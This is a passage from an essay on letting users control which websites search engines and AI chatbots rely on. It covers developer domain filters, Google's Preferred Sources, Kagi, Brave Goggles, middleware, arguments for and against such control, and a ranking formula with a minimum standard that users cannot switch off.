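|---|---|---|
| Blocking or allowing domains | Whether named sites can appear at all | The newspaper with Sabherwal's column disappears |
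| Raising or lowering domains | How much named sites count | Mayo Clinic's page moves up |
| Choosing a third party's ranking | Whose judgement applies to all sites | A medical association's order replaces the search engine's |
| Setting the rule | How the ranking treats every page | Pages from hospitals outrank newspaper columns |

### Domain filters

Developers get the strictest filters. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Web search*, a filter on a domain also covers its subdomains, so blocking Sabherwal's newspaper would remove its news as well as her column. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a narrower filter. A developer can add a path to the domain to block, for example, only the newspaper's health section. But paths work only for searching. Claude's separate tool for fetching pages ignores any entry with a path, so Claude could still open the column through a link in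 the conversation.

An organisation can also set a list for all its developers. Anthropic says a developer's list can narrow the organisation's list but not override it. Users have less control than the organisation or the developer, and get a filter only if the developer builds one into the app.

Google's search tool for developers may accept only block lists. Posit, whose software connects to several providers' models, shows only that option for Google, but it also omits OpenAI's support for block lists, so its information on Google could be out of date too.

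Filters can also fail. A developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or 6%. One developer's tests do not establish how common the fault is. The developer could detect it only because OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, which is a practical reason to let users inspect sources as well as filter them.

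### Google's Preferred Sources

Google's Preferred Sources lets ordinary users pick websites they want to see more often in Top Stories, the news box in Google's search results. It launched in the United States and India in August 2025, and in May 2026 Google extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Keverenge (2026), in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*, reports that Google is now merging it with the follow button in Discover, a personalised feed, under the name Favorites.

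The feature may not change what Google's AI reads. Press Gazette wrote in August that people can curate the sources Google uses to generate AI answers. But Google's announcement, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, mentions only labels that make links from chosen sites easier to spot, and PPC Land also describes a badge. If Google and PPC Land are right, a person who picks Mayo Clinic will notice its link more easily but get the same answer.

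Google has published figures on how many websites people have picked, first in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* and next in *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026).

| Date | Different websites picked |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nearly 90,000 |
| April 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Over 345,000 |
| August 2026 | Over 600,000 |

A site picked by one reader adds as much to this count as a site picked by a million. PPC Land pointed out in August that Google had not published how many people used the feature. Google has since said that usage grew more than sevenfold in 2026, but the number of users is still unknown because Google gave no starting figure. Google also says that people click twice as often on sites they have picked, but it has not disclosed the baseline, and people may pick a site just as they are starting to read it more.

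Readers can pick only a whole domain or subdomain. Someone who trusts a newspaper's reporters but not its health columnists cannot make that distinction unless the newspaper keeps its health pages on a separate subdomain.

Most people will probably never use such settings. In its 2024 ruling that Google had an illegal search monopoly, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, although Google dominated the overall market. Some Edge users may like Microsoft's products, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap. A more visible control might help a little. *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test of a "Source preferences" button in AI Mode's list of citations, where people are most likely to notice a source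 they distrust.

### Kagi and Brave

Kagi, a search engine that charges a subscription instead of showing ads, lets users block, lower, raise or pin any domain. Its chatbot, Kagi Assistant, can apply the same settings when it searches, so they affect the evidence the model receives and not just the labels on its links. Kagi had only about 50,000 subscribers in mid-2025, and people who pay for a search engine are presumably more willing than most people to change its settings.

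Brave, a browser company with its own search index, introduced Goggles in 2022. A Goggle is a public text file of rules that Brave applies to its own results to raise, lower or discard pages whose addresses match a pattern. One Goggle removes the thousand or so most popular websites, and others favour news from the political left or right.

Users can write their own ranking rules in a Goggle or adopt someone else's. Anyone can read the file before using it, which makes it much easier to inspect than Google's Q*. But the rules work mainly on web addresses, so they can favour hospital websites but cannot assess the accuracy of a hospital's page.

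In August, Google announced a control for Discover that lets readers describe in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of. This is easier than writing a Goggle, but readers cannot check exactly how Google's systems interpret the request.

### The case for control

The main argument for user control has three premises:

1. Reasonable people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about which sources to rely on.
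2. No company should settle those disagreements for everyone.
3. People can adjust the signals without making their answers much less accurate.

The trade-off between showing false pages and hiding true ones supports the first premise, because a single ranking cannot suit two people who weigh those errors differently. Someone with mild indigestion might want only pages that are very likely to be right. Someone who has tried every standard treatment for a rare disease might consider missing a true page twice as bad as reading a false one. This person should want any page with more than a 33% chance of being right, according to the formula for that trade-off.

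However, this justifies letting people choose how cautious the ranking is, but not letting them change the estimate of each site's accuracy. Someone who raises a site because they are sure it is right replaces the search engine's estimate with their own. None of the products above separates the two choices.

The second premise is most persuasive when one search supplier serves several chatbots, because switching chatbots then changes little. Khan and colleagues argue that ways for users to "calibrate or override source preferences" could become essential for matching answers to people's own judgements of trust. But a company still has to choose a default, and if few people change it, it will apply to nearly everyone.

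Some evidence supports the third premise. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. The average ratings of a politically balanced group correlated at about 0.9 with those of professional fact-checkers. But an average can be accurate even when many of the individual ratings are not, and a personal setting depends on one person's judgment. The participants also tended to distrust outlets they did not know, so their ratings would not have protected an obscure but accurate site.

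A separate argument, about security, is that manipulation can cost more when users are divided among many rankings. Suppose a manipulator can push a page to the top of a ranking for $1,000, and 10 million people use that ranking. If those people were divided among ten rankings that each required a separate $1,000 attack, reaching all of them would cost $10,000. But if the same planted page worked on all ten, the cost would still be $1,000. Personal lists of favourite sites applied to one search index are closer to that second case. A scammer also doesn't need to reach everyone, and could target whichever ranking is easiest to manipulate.

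### The case against

The most serious objection to user control is that people will use it to avoid being corrected. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), by William Hart and colleagues, combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants and found a moderate preference for information that agreed with people's existing views (an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation). The preference could reverse when opposing information was useful for a task, so a person who needs to treat an illness may be more open to such information than one following a political argument.

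*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), by Ronald Robertson and colleagues, compared the news Google showed American volunteers with the news they chose to read. The volunteers' choices were more partisan and included more unreliable sites than the search results did. A ranking that followed those choices would probably have made their reading worse.

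Neither study tested lasting settings. Someone who calmly draws up a list of trusted sites may choose better than someone who clicks on an annoying headline, and the list may be closer to what that person wants on reflection. But they could go years without reviewing it.

In *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles*, Southern (2026) argues that Google's tools reward publishers whom readers already trust. People can only choose sites they know exist, and Google's new button lets publishers ask visitors to their own pages to choose them. This mostly helps large publishers, but it could also help a small one with loyal readers. For example, Faroese speakers could favour their local newspaper even if no American organisation had rated it.

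Filters are also riskier in a chatbot than in a list of links, because a confident answer can hide how one-sided its sources are. A chatbot could reduce this risk by telling users when their settings have excluded pages with a different view.

The harm can also reach other people. A parent who blocks health agencies may make decisions about a child's vaccinations, and an infection can spread beyond the family. This objection has limits, because parents are already free to choose bad newspapers and websites. It gives a company a reason not to hide strong contrary evidence, but denying people any choice of sources would require a much stronger argument.

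Finally, giving users control makes them do work that reputation signals were supposed to save them. A company could also blame a bad answer on a user's settings, even if it had provided a poor default or made the settings hard to understand.

### Middleware

Middleware, meaning independent services that filter or rank a platform's content on users' behalf, could spare users much of this work. A Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it for large platforms in the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (2020). A person might choose a ranking run by a newspaper, a church or a medical association. The group mainly aimed to reduce a few companies' power over political debate, and did not expect middleware to eliminate false content. A university could offer a ranking that favours credible sources, but conspiracy theorists could also offer one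 that favours unreliable sources.

Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, supported the idea but raised practical problems in *Making Middleware Work* (2021). Outside services might be unable to process a platform's enormous volume of content, or to make enough money. Several services might each have to pay people to review the same material. The services might also need private data about users and their friends.

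Some of these problems are smaller for web search, because the pages are mostly public and Brave can apply a Goggle itself without showing anyone's searches to the Goggle's author. A static file is cheap to run, but judging sites well still costs money. A business that does this can also be vulnerable. The FTC's restrictions, for example, cut NewsGuard off from many potential customers. People would also try to manipulate a popular ranking, perhaps by bribing its editors or buying the organisation that runs it.

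### What a filter cannot change

All these controls mainly change what the model receives, and the model can still favor some sources over others. Blocking a site works regardless, because the model never receives its pages. Raising a site in the results is less reliable. If a user moves Expedia's hotels to the top, a model that avoids Expedia may still recommend a hotel from Booking.com.

Khan and colleagues and Song and colleagues found that general instructions to ignore the source often fail, so a setting that only adds such an instruction to the prompt may do little. A developer could instead hide web addresses while the model chooses sources and restore them for the citations. In nine of the eleven models that Song and colleagues compared, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the extra preference that appeared when they revealed the sources. But hiding addresses would also remove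 useful evidence about reliability, and much of the measured preference remained without them. The developer should therefore test whether raising a site in the rankings changes the answers as well as the search results.

### Adjustable weights above a fixed floor

A compromise would let users adjust how much each source counts but keep a minimum standard that they could not switch off. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weighting rule needs only one more term:

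score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s) × u(s)

Here u(s) is the user's adjustment for a source, with 1 meaning no change. The search engine might limit it to between 0.5 and 2. In the earlier example, the health agency's page scored 0.63 and the blog post 0.425. A user who set u(s) to 1.5 for the blog would raise the post's score to about 0.64, just above the agency's.

The floor has to be a separate check on the page that no adjustment can override, because limiting the adjustment does not provide one. Suppose a forum post claims that lemons cure cancer and has a similarity of 0.85. With a weight of 0.40, it scores 0.34, but a user who doubled the forum's weight would raise the score to 0.68 and put the post above the agency's page.

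Fraud is the easiest case for a floor. Nobody who wants to buy shoes from Russell & Bromley would choose a fake copy of its shop, so removing it gives users what they want. Dangerous medical claims are harder, because some people want to read them. Sabherwal's column should pass, since it carries little risk and a reader who follows Ayurveda has an understandable reason to favour it. But whatever the user's settings, the model should not treat a page telling people with diabetes to stop taking insulin as ordinary evidence.

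The company that runs the search could set the floor quickly, but it would regain some of the power that user control was meant to limit. A government would have more democratic authority, but a government that had rewritten its own vaccine page could treat the correct advice as dangerous. An independent medical panel would know more about health, but such a panel might have rejected Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause ulcers in 1984.

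The social network Bluesky already uses a version of this arrangement. People can subscribe to labels and filters from independent moderators. They cannot turn off Bluesky's own moderation in its official app, but they can switch to another app on the same open network. Search users can't leave as easily, because a rival search service needs its own expensive index or results from a company such as Google.

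The search company should probably administer the floor under narrow, published rules, while outside experts decide medical appeals and an auditor checks for political or linguistic bias. The rules should apply to specific claims and pages, so that a whole newspaper isn't removed because of one dangerous article. For most medical claims, the floor could require showing a warning and the strongest contrary evidence instead of removing the page.
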